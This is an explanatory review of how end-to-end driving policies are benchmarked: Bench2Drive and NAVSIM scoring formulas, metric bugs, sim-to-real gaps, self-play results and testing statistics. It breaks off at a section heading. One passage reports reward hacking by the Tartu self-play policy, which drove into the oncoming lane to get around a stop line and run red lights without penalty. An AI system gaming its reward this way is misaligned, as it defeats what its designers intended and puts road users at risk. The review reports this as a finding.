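*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the closed-loop benchmark that most researchers now use for end-to-end driving. It has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, five for each of 44 types of situation. According to *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a policy succeeds on a route if it reaches the end without a disqualifying infraction, and driving too slowly does not disqualify it. The success rate counts the same failure whether the car scrapes a bollard or runs over a pedestrian.

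The driving score separates them. For *n* routes it is:

*DS* = (1/*n*) Σ *RC*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ₁ × *p*ᵢ₂ × …

Here *RC*ᵢ is the percentage of route *i* that the car completed, and each *p* is a penalty factor for one infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factors at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

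Suppose a policy finishes a route but hits another car and later runs a red light. Its score is 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. An overly cautious policy breaks no rules on the same route but stops for good after 45 per cent of it, so it scores 45 and ranks higher.

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the multiplied factors with a single fraction, 1/(1 + Σ *c* × number of infractions). The coefficient *c* is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. The first policy now scores 100/(1 + 0.70 + 0.40) ≈ 47.6, more than the timid one.

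| Invented run | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes, hits a car and runs a red light | 42 | 47.6 |
| Stops for good at 45 per cent, no infractions | 45 | 45 |
| Finishes, hits one pedestrian | 50 | 50 |
| Finishes, hits three pedestrians | 12.5 | 25 |

Under both versions, a car that knocks down a pedestrian and then completes the route scores higher than one that stops harmlessly after 45 per cent of it.

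CARLA changed the formula because entrants could raise their scores by choosing when to stop. For example, a policy might hit a vehicle in every tenth of a long route. Under the old rule, it would score 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 by stopping after two tenths, and only 0.6 by finishing. Under the new rule, it scores 8.3 by stopping there and 12.5 by finishing. As a side effect, the change doubled the score of a car that hits three pedestrians and finishes the route.

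Bench2Drive still multiplies penalties, but researchers score it under two protocols. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that CARLA's own protocol multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. The usual Bench2Drive protocol reports speed separately, as "efficiency", and allows more time. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under CARLA's protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

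The choice of scoring protocol affects which driving style looks best. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a trained model rates possible speeds for safety, and a simple rule picks among those that pass. Switching the rule from the median of these speeds to the fastest raised efficiency from 176 to 253 but lowered the driving score from 74.3 to 69.5 and the success rate from 49 to 40 per cent. Under a protocol that penalized slow driving, the gap between the two settings might shrink or reverse.

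### The PDM score

*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper behind the benchmark of that name, describes a test on recordings of real driving. A planner receives the sensor data and commits to one path for the next four seconds. The software moves the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements, and then calculates five subscores between 0 and 1:

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
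- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- **EP** (ego progress) compares the distance covered with what a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, could safely manage.
- **TTC** (time to collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit something at its present speed and heading.
- **C** (comfort) depends on limits for acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes.

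The PDM score, short for Predictive Driver Model score, combines them:

*PDMS* = *NC* × *DAC* × (5*EP* + 5*TTC* + 2*C*) / 12

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. A comfortable plan that makes full progress but passes dangerously close to a cyclist gets (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 58. A plan that stands still on an open road gets (0 + 5 + 2)/12, which is also 58.

The weights come from PDM-Closed and an earlier planning competition. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 challenge would have kept their places under equal weights. This is a good reason to trust the formula for ranking entries, but it doesn't show whether a near miss is as bad as standing still.

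The evaluator scores each scene separately and then averages the scores. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that putting the average subscores into the formula will not reproduce the result, because an average of products generally differs from the product of averages. It also notes that the planner cannot react during the four seconds, so the score does not measure extended closed-loop driving.

### Hard routes and ordinary miles

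Bench2Drive's designers built each route around a difficult situation, and each route is only about 150 metres long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026). The whole benchmark covers about 33 kilometres, with a new hazard roughly every 150 metres, which is more often than on any ordinary road. A success rate of 90 per cent on Bench2Drive therefore does not mean that a car would fail on one journey in ten.

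To turn the results into a rate for ordinary driving, a tester would need to know how often the car meets each type of situation:

failures per kilometre = Σ *f*ₖ*q*ₖ

Here *f*ₖ is the number of times per kilometre that the car meets situation *k*, and *q*ₖ is the probability that it fails there. Bench2Drive roughly estimates each *q*ₖ from five routes, weights all 44 situation types equally, and does not measure *f*ₖ.

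Suppose one policy fails on one of the five routes with an opening car door, and another fails on one of the five with an approaching ambulance. They have the same success rate, but in a city where cars encounter a thousand opening doors for every ambulance, the first policy would fail about a thousand times as often if those failure rates held. Five routes are also too few to measure *q*ₖ well, since a policy that fails in one case in ten will pass all five about 59 per cent of the time.

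Driving scores also depend on route length. *AdaWM* (2025) contrasts Bench2Drive's short routes with those of the CARLA leaderboard, which run for 7 to 10 kilometres. A policy that hits another vehicle once per kilometre would have a collision on about 15 per cent of 150-metre routes, and its driving score would be about 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 60 = 94. On a single 8-kilometre route, the same policy would score 100 × 0.6⁸, or about 1.7.

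NAVSIM also selects difficult scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a baseline that holds its speed and heading constant scores 79, while the human drivers score 91. NAVSIM then removes scenes in which this baseline scores above 80, as well as scenes in which the human scores below 80, partly to get rid of faulty annotations. After filtering, the baseline's score falls to 22 and the human score rises to 95. The human score is therefore somewhat inflated, because the filter removes the humans' worst scenes.

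### The best current results

Scores on both benchmarks are now close to the maximum. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the highest Bench2Drive result so far, with a driving score of 97.71 and a success rate of 92.73 per cent. This is slightly better than the result of PDM-Lite, an expert program that reads the exact positions of everything in the simulator.

The result is for a whole system, in which a learned model called AutoMoT does part of the driving and separately written "skills" handle jobs such as passing an obstacle. A vision-language model helps choose the skills, and a safety filter checks the final commands. AutoMoT alone scores 89.68, with a success rate of 75.45 per cent. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) re-ran eight published models. The best of those that drive from sensor data was TFv6, with a driving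 score of 94.47 and a success rate of 85.91 per cent.

Huang and colleagues improved the system's skills partly by studying failures on Bench2Drive's own routes, so they also froze an early version and tested it on a newer set of 220 routes with the same 44 types of situation. AutoMoT's success rate on these routes rose from 66.4 to 88.6 per cent, which is good evidence that the skills were not merely fitted to particular streets.

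A third set, the 36 longer routes of Longest6, was never used for development. On these routes, the latest version raised AutoMoT's driving score from 25 to 52. It completed 91 per cent of the average route, so it lost 9 points to unfinished driving and 39 to infractions. Longer routes give penalties more chances to multiply, which may explain much of the fall from 97.71, but a score of 52 still reflects many infractions.

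On NAVSIM, *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a PDM score of 94.6 for its planner, DrivoR, after training with extra simulated data. PDM-Closed scores 89.1, and human drivers score 95.

A high average can still include many collisions. DriveSuprim, another leading planner, has a PDM score of 93.5 and averages 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. Over NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, the missing 1.4 points correspond to at least 170 collisions. The scenes total about thirteen and a half hours, so the planner causes a collision roughly every five minutes. A real car with this planner would surely crash less often, because it could revise its plan, other drivers could react, and most driving is easier than these scenes, but the score does not measure how much less often.

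### Whether NAVSIM predicts Bench2Drive

NAVSIM is much cheaper to run than a closed-loop simulator, so researchers would like to know whether it gives the same ranking. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 methods and found eight with complete scores on both benchmarks. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

In this formula, *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical rankings. Between the PDM score and the driving score, one method moved two places, four moved one, and three kept their places, so the sum of *d*² is 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/504 ≈ 0.90.

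| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| PDM score | 0.90 |
| Ego progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area compliance | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

Displacement error, the older open-loop measure of distance from the human driver's path, had no significant correlation with driving score across seven methods. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs in their table give about −0.14, which is also not significant. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, had the smallest error and the second-lowest driving score.

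The PDM score is a clear improvement on displacement error. Surprisingly, progress predicted the driving score better than collision avoidance did. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying drivable area compliance by progress, with no collision term, gave the same correlation of 0.90 as the full formula. They attribute the weak result for collisions to a ceiling effect, since all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that measure and small differences decided the ranking.

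SafeDrive was the method that moved two places, from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, where its driving score was 66.77. On NAVSIM, it had the best scores of all eight methods for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. Wang and colleagues conclude that SafeDrive is too cautious, which barely lowers its score in a four-second test but leads to slow-driving penalties and timeouts on a full route.

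That explanation is plausible but has two weaknesses. First, the study mostly uses the Bench2Drive protocol, which leaves slow-driving penalties out of the driving score. Second, SafeDrive's NAVSIM progress score of 84.3 was the third highest of the eight, and Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 made less progress but still beat it on Bench2Drive by 7 and 9 points. SafeDrive may get stuck in reactive traffic in ways NAVSIM cannot detect, or it may have trouble turning its planned paths into steering. Examining its individual Bench2Drive failures would help determine the cause.

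With only eight methods, a rough 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98, and for the collision measure's 0.45 from about −0.4 to 0.9. The data therefore cannot establish that progress is a better predictor than collision avoidance. Most of the driving scores come from single runs, and Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of one model at about 5 points. The methods also differ in their networks, sensors and training data.

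Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest methods, which are at the bottom of both rankings. Among the other five, the correlation drops to 0.6, so NAVSIM would be less useful for choosing between two strong planners than the overall correlation suggests. Even a perfect correlation would show only that one test can stand in for another that takes more resources, and the study contains no data about crashes on real roads.

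### When the benchmark steers the car

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Bench2Drive's default controller, which is meant to turn the policy's path into steering, sometimes steers towards the route's next target point instead. The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point on the policy's path and another towards the target point. It uses the second whenever that angle is smaller or the car has strayed too far. The designers meant this to smooth the steering on straight roads, but in some scenarios it replaced the policy's steering in more than half of the frames.

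The researchers switched the override off for UniAD and VAD, a similar model, on a ten-route subset that developers often use. They also corrected the spacing of the target points to match the training data. For comparison, they tested a program that uses no sensor data, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the target points.

| Driver | Default | Without override | With target points also corrected |
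|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

Without the override, UniAD's success rate fell from 30 per cent to zero, so much of its apparent skill had come from the controller. VAD hardly changed. Under the default settings, the program with no sensors scored within five points of both models. It successfully completed two of the ten routes, and each model completed three.

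The effect appears smaller on the full benchmark. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 on the 220 routes, compared with 45.81 in the published figures that Wang and colleagues used. It would still rank last among their eight methods. Of the eight models in the audit, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller, so the override cannot explain the high scores of leaders such as TFv6. But it makes older comparisons unreliable, because it greatly helped only one of the two models that use the controller and didn't help the other.

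Bench2Drive's comfort score divides a drive into one-second segments and counts those in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the software used the wrong sampling rate, which doubled the measured jerk, and mixed up degrees and radians. Moving cars failed almost every segment, while a stationary car passed them all. Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still.

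UniAD and VAD had the best comfort scores but stood still for nearly half the time, so using that score to choose a smooth ride would have favoured models that got stuck. Correcting the errors and scoring comfort by distance instead of time reduced the correlation to 0.06.

### Dangers that the scores miss

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) introduces FluidTest, a method in which people judge danger directly. Annotators compare the path a planner chose with the path the expert driver took, and decide whether the planner's path adds a threat. The 151 scenes come from a Waymo dataset of "long-tail" situations, which are individually rare but come in many varieties. Software agents then sort the threats into 32 types drawn from California's driver handbook, and people review the results.

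All three planners in the test score well by the field's usual measures. Poutine's paths added at least one threat in 65 per cent of scenes, compared with 53 per cent for VMA, an in-house planner, and 51 per cent for RAP. Poutine's paths were also the closest to the expert's on average, and RAP's were the furthest. The size of a deviation doesn't determine how dangerous it is, because a small one can take the car towards a cyclist and a large one may be another safe route.

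The dataset's Rater Feedback Score rewards paths that resemble ones human raters approved. Even in the top tenth of scenes by that score, 40 per cent of the paths added a threat. In one scene, the planner did not yield to a cyclist, although the expert did. The planner still received the maximum score of 10 because the raters' preferred path did not yield either.

These percentages are not crash rates, because Sun and colleagues told annotators to be conservative and to include possible future risks, and many of the 32 threat types concern poor driving quality. Threats of collision appeared in 17 per cent of Poutine's paths, 16 per cent of VMA's and 9 per cent of RAP's. The expert's path counts as free of added threats by definition, so the test does not measure how often another competent human would have been marked down. The three researchers who labelled the scenes agreed on 79 per cent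 of them, but two annotators from outside the project were less consistent.

Sun and colleagues also compared the NAVSIM scenes that each of five leading planners failed with a PDM score of zero. Any two planners shared only 17 to 44 per cent of their failures. The researchers see this as a defect in the PDM score, because a good measure should identify scenes that are hard for every planner. But the planners may instead have different weaknesses. If so, a developer cannot assume that scenes that exposed one planner's faults will expose the next one's.

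### The case for benchmarks

Researchers built these benchmarks to compare methods, which requires a much less accurate simulator than supporting a safety claim does. If simulated pedestrians are too easy to see, every policy's score may rise by a similar amount, so the ranking may not change. But the same flaw would lead researchers to underestimate how many people a car will injure.

Shared tests that are easy to run also correct mistaken beliefs within the field. In NAVSIM's 2024 challenge, 143 teams submitted 463 entries. On the NAVSIM benchmark, TransFuser, a fairly simple method, could match UniAD, which needs far more computing power to train. Without a shared test, each group could have kept reporting success on its own data.

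Benchmarks can also help identify which parts of a system matter. *Bench2Drive-Plan* replaced the exact object positions that the planner PLUTO normally receives from the simulator with VAD's camera-based perception. PLUTO's driving score fell only from 64.74 to 61.37, which suggests that better perception would not prevent most of its failures in this simulator. Huang and colleagues removed the checks that their system makes before handing control back to the learned model. On 62 routes, successes fell from 60 to 55, and vehicle collisions rose from none to four. They ran each version only once, so chance may account for some of the difference, but the four new collisions are a good reason to keep the checks.

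The defence has limits even for rankings, because the steering override affected some models more than others and a two-point lead means little when repeated runs differ by five. Guan and colleagues recommend that papers state the benchmark version, controller, safety components and random seeds, and that researchers support broad claims with at least one test on real recordings and one in reactive simulation.

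Engineers may learn more from the failed routes than from the overall result. TFv6 had a success rate of 85.91 per cent, so it failed on 31 of the 220 routes. Like the crashes that adversarial tests find, those failures are worth investigating even before anyone knows how common they would be on real streets.

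## Whether simulated results carry over to the road

TFv6 failed 31 routes in the CARLA simulator. Its failure rate would be the same on real streets only if CARLA reproduced everything that affects it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes two ways a mismatch misleads testers. If the simulator is easier than real roads, it creates false confidence, because the policy passes tests that it would fail on the road. A simulator can also create false alarms, which lead engineers to spend time on faults that the real car doesn't have.

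### What a simulator has to get right

If a policy uses cameras, the simulated images have to cause the same mistakes as real images would. A simulated street can look realistic to a person and still lack the low sun that hides a cyclist. The simulator also has to match the vehicle's dynamics. At 50 kilometres per hour, an extra 0.2 seconds between the brake command and the braking adds almost three metres to the stopping distance.

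Simulated road users have to react as people would, for example by slowing down when the car edges into their lane. The simulator also needs the local traffic rules, including exactly when a car counts as having run a red light. Errors in these parts can combine. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even minor discrepancies in a model can propagate and significantly change the result.

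As with Bench2Drive, the overall failure rate also depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose a car fails at one pedestrian crossing in 10,000 in ordinary conditions and at one in 500 on wet nights. If 1 per cent of simulated crossings take place on wet nights, the car fails 119 times per million crossings in simulation. If the share on real roads is 10 per cent, it fails 290 times per million there. Such a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use is called distribution shift.

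### Good enough for training

A simulator can be good for training a driving policy but poor for measuring its risk. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in the CARLA simulator and used it to drive a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, without any training on real roads. In CARLA, the policy had received a perfect overhead picture of its surroundings, which no real camera can supply, so *Sim2Real-AD* added software that builds a rough one from the van's camera. A second program translated the policy's outputs into commands suited to the van, after about 30 minutes of calibration.

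The van followed other cars, avoided obstacles and handled stop signs. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and it shows that CARLA was realistic enough for learning those skills. But a collision rate measured in CARLA would be a poor estimate of the van's risk, because the simulated car has perfect sight and different steering.

Training can benefit from unrealistic conditions. Engineers may make simulated pedestrians run into the road every minute to give the policy more practice, or vary the tyres' grip more than real weather does. When a simulator is used to estimate risk, however, its failure rates must match real ones to within a known margin in the domain where the car will drive, and testers must correct for any dangerous events they have made more common.

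### Gigaflow's 17.5 years

Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple, produced one of the most impressive safety figures in this field. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The policy learned entirely by self-play, without recordings of human driving. Each simulated world held up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to large vehicles, and the same policy controlled them all. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby objects, so it never had to interpret a camera image.

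The researchers trained the policy in traffic with varied and often badly behaved drivers. They gave each driver its own reward weights, which made some cautious and others likely to run red lights. Up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply at arbitrary moments. No city has traffic like this, but the policy learned from it to cope with drivers it could not predict.

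The finished policy then beat the best earlier specialist on three outside benchmarks, without retraining for any of them. It averaged 94.7 over three sets of CARLA routes, against 88.3 for a program written for CARLA. On nuPlan, which uses recorded scenes from four cities, it scored 93.8 against 92.2. On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it scored 99.16 against at most 94.3 on the researchers' own combined measure.

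In the tests on recorded scenes, in both nuPlan and Waymax, simple rules controlled the speed of the other cars. Human drivers had supplied the cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths. The paper's abstract describes these tests as driving "amidst human drivers".

The average of 17.5 years between incidents comes from a separate test inside Gigaflow. Each world had 50 cars, all driven by copies of the policy set to put safety first. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, restored ordinary traffic-light timings and made each car appear slightly larger to the others, which encouraged wider gaps. The narrowest road user was 1.5 metres wide, so the test included no pedestrians. Any collision or departure from the road counted as an incident, but running a red light did not.

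Each run lasted ten minutes, so the 17.5 years is an average over many cars and runs. It corresponds to just over 3 million kilometres, at a mean speed of about 20 kilometres per hour. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 vehicle-kilometres for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. The comparison disadvantages the policy because its incidents include even the lightest touch, but it also greatly favours the policy because real drivers, unlike the policy, have to share the road with people who are drunk, lost or in a hurry.

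Results from Waymax show how much the other traffic matters. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes, or about 98 hours of driving. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that the policy had caused five and could have avoided them. That is about one such collision every 20 hours, compared with one incident of any kind every 153,000 hours or so (17.5 years) when the policy drove among copies of itself. The two tests differ in other ways, including errors in the recorded data, so the other drivers don't explain the whole difference. But the difference is far too large to treat the 17.5-year figure as a property of the policy alone.

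When failures are very rare, the simulator's own bugs also become important. During development, the researchers found that rare software errors would account for most of the remaining collisions and off-road events. Some cars were recorded as leaving the road because of gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. Watching videos of incidents exposed such errors, but this method cannot reveal a bug that hides a collision, because there is no incident to watch.

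Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the 17.5 years as a measure of the policy's "unprecedented robustness" in simulation. They also believe their test is the first to show simulated city traffic running robustly for long periods while every car makes its own decisions. They acknowledge that they worked only in simulation, and that claims about the physical world would first require a way to transfer the policy there.

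### A policy for Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to put a policy of this kind into a real car. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), published in August, reports their first results. They trained policies by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, then tested them on the same CARLA routes as Gigaflow. On the CARLA leaderboard's original test routes, their main policy had a driving score of 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's.

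The Tartu policy lost most of its points for breaking rules and also left 16 per cent of the average route unfinished. Collisions with other road users explain little of the gap between the two policies, which had broadly similar numbers of them.

The researchers examined 110 of the policy's red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their simulator penalises a car for touching the stop line on red, whereas CARLA also penalises one that has passed the line but not yet fully entered the junction. Most of the violations therefore came from the two simulators defining a red-light violation differently.

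The other 16 per cent were reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the Tartu simulator, the stop line at a traffic light covers only the lane that enters the junction. The policy had learned to move into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and cross on red without a penalty. Counting red-light penalties in the training simulator would not have revealed this, because the count would have had the same loophole as the reward. Testing the policy in a simulator with a different rule exposed the fault.

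Stop signs caused trouble because the map didn't distinguish them from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu. The researchers treated them all as give-way signs and set no penalty for driving past one. They reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent, the policy had nobody to give way to, and in 24 per cent it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The benchmark counts them all as the same infraction.

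The low score does not refute the Gigaflow result. The Tartu networks have about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's, and the main one trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow's policy had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies had not driven on CARLA's roads before the test. Sisask and colleagues suspect that this is why their policy sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns. They cannot explain why Gigaflow had so few red-light violations, since as far as they can tell Gigaflow modelled the lights in much the same way as they did.

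Their experience also shows how hard it can be to move a policy between simulators, let alone onto a road. Early versions made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The researchers solved this by randomly strengthening or weakening each training car's steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent, without including these changes in the policy's inputs. They say the policy must also learn to handle hidden objects and faulty detections before it can drive in Tartu. So far it has trained with perfect information about everything nearby.

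### Conventions that people do not share

In another test, Sisask and colleagues arranged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that had to give way. Copies of the policy drove both cars, which never collided. But in 59 per cent of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way instead. When the researchers hid the give-way lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The copies evidently settled who went first in some way that had little to do with the law. A human driver on the main road might not slow down if the policy pulled out in front of them.

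Self-play can produce such habits because the reward seldom specifies one way to cooperate. A fleet of copies would be just as safe if every car drove on the left as on the right. Varying the reward weights, as Gigaflow did, only partly solves this.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried adding a small amount of human driving. They first trained an imitation policy τ on recordings, then used it to restrain a self-play policy π through an extra term in the training loss:

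*L* = *L*_PPO + λ E[ *D*_KL( τ(· | *o*) ‖ π(· | *o*) ) ]

*L*_PPO is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. *D*_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π's action probabilities are from τ's for an observation *o*, and is zero when they match. The expectation E averages over the situations that π itself reaches, and λ sets how strongly training pulls π towards the human style.

The policies were tested on 10,000 recorded Waymo scenes kept out of training. In one version of the test, copies of the policy controlled all the road users. In the other, the policy controlled one car and the others repeated their recorded movements. A collision counts as "at fault" if the policy's car caused it.

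| Human driving used in training | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed humans | At-fault collisions with replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds. Three hours brought them to 0.6 per cent, and more data did not help further. Collisions also became milder. With human data, 2 per cent of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 23 per cent without it. However, cars left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes with 30 minutes of data compared with 0.6 per cent without any.

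The table's most troubling result for anyone who relies on self-play tests is in the bottom row, where a policy with a collision rate of 0.0 per cent among its copies caused a collision in 0.8 per cent of scenes with replayed humans. A 0.0 per cent rate among copies is therefore weak evidence of safety in mixed traffic, although recorded drivers are a harsh substitute for real people because they cannot react. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far any of these results would carry over to the road.

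Better simulated humans would make both kinds of test more informative. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a model of human driving to guide self-play, as Cornelisse's team did, but its model was large rather than small and its main purpose was to create other road users for testing. Its simulated drivers reacted to the car under test and avoided many of the false collisions that occur when drivers trained by imitation fail to respond. They also scored higher on a Waymo test of realism than drivers trained by self-play alone.

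### Measuring the gap

The most direct check is to run the same test in a simulator and in reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) does this with a small robot car on indoor tracks and a detailed simulated copy of both. It compares two driving systems, an end-to-end network that uses a camera and a modular system that uses depth measurements. It also tests two mixtures of simulation and reality. In one, the real car drives around the track but receives only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the car uses its real sensors and the software inserts virtual objects into their data.

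On an easy course, both systems succeeded every time in every kind of test. The table gives the share of runs that failed on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room.

| System and course | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
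| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

The simulated results were too pessimistic in the first row and too optimistic in the other two. The end-to-end network had trained only on real camera images, which may be why it failed with simulated ones. In the unfamiliar room, something in the real background that the simulation left out apparently caused the network to make errors.

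The researchers traced the modular system's failures by giving it the exact positions of the obstacles. It then succeeded in all eight real runs, so its perception had been at fault. The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate. The radius of its left turns was 45 per cent too small, but its right turns were much closer to the real car's, perhaps because the simulator had been calibrated on right turns. The tests involved few runs and a toy-sized car, so the percentages won't apply to a robotaxi. But they show that the same simulator can underestimate one system's performance and overestimate another's, so no single correction factor would fix its results.

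Rankings can also change. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses "performance flip" for cases where the best method in simulation isn't the best on the track. Good overall agreement can hide a difference that matters. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) reports that traffic on its platform, which mixes physical and virtual testing, correlated strongly with real traffic but had more pronounced oscillations. The paper judges the platform highly credible, which may be fair for traffic flow in general, but a test of emergency braking could depend on those oscillations.

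Of the 235 studies of the reality gap that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, only 61 measured it in more than one of four areas: sensor data, system behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Measuring only one makes it hard to tell whether an error in the simulated images, for example, affects whether the vehicle hits someone. The new UN rules require manufacturers to validate their virtual tests, but *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) found that five existing approaches to assessing simulations rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models. These approaches also assess models one at a time, although a driving simulator combines many.

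*Sim2Val* (2025) offers a way to use a simulator that is known to be imperfect. Its researchers took events from road tests of an end-to-end policy, such as junctions and stops, and recreated each one in simulation. The simulator replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the policy drive for eight. This produced pairs of real and simulated results for the same event, which they combined using a standard statistical method called control variates:

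estimate = *R* − β(*S*_paired − *S*_all)

*R* is the average real result, *S*_paired is the average simulated result for the same events, and *S*_all is the average over a much larger set of simulated events. The weight β depends on how strongly real and simulated results are correlated.

Suppose a car leaves cyclists an average of 1.50 metres in 100 real encounters, 1.60 metres in simulated copies of them, and 1.80 metres in a larger set of 10,000 simulated encounters. With β = 1, the estimate for the road is 1.50 − (1.60 − 1.80) = 1.70 metres. The formula adds 20 centimetres because the 100 real encounters were tighter than usual. The simulator's 10-centimetre overestimate cancels out if the larger set represents the encounters the car will have on the road.

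With enough simulated events, this method can reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. At ρ = 0.7, the variance falls by about half, so a company would need about half as many real events for the same precision. If the simulator is useless, ρ is close to zero and the company gains no precision, but it also isn't misled.

The road measurements in *Sim2Val* included distance from the lane's centre and distance to the nearest road user, which can be measured in every event. Serious crashes are much harder to study this way. A hundred real encounters with cyclists will almost certainly include no serious crash, so they cannot show whether the simulator predicts serious crashes correctly.

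## How much testing rare crashes require

A hundred encounters with cyclists without a serious crash practically rule out that a car hits one cyclist in ten. But they are not enough to distinguish a car that hits one in a thousand from a car that hits one in a million.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on *p* with 95 per cent confidence is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

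(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 per cent, and a million give a bound of about three in a million.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that "95 per cent confidence", in the classical sense used here, means that a clean record would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. It is easily misread as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, because cars with different failure rates can produce the same clean record. A car that never fails will complete 100 clean trials, and a car that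 fails on average once in 200 trials will do so about 60 per cent of the time.

The 3 comes from the choice of 95 per cent confidence. At 99 per cent it becomes 4.6, and at 50 per cent, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, it becomes 0.7. A single failure during the test raises the 95 per cent figure from 3 to about 4.7.

The derivation also assumes that *p* stays the same during and after the test, so a thousand trials in dry weather give a bound only for dry weather. A thousand near-copies of one encounter at one junction provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials, because a policy that handles one of them will probably handle them all.

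### 275 million miles

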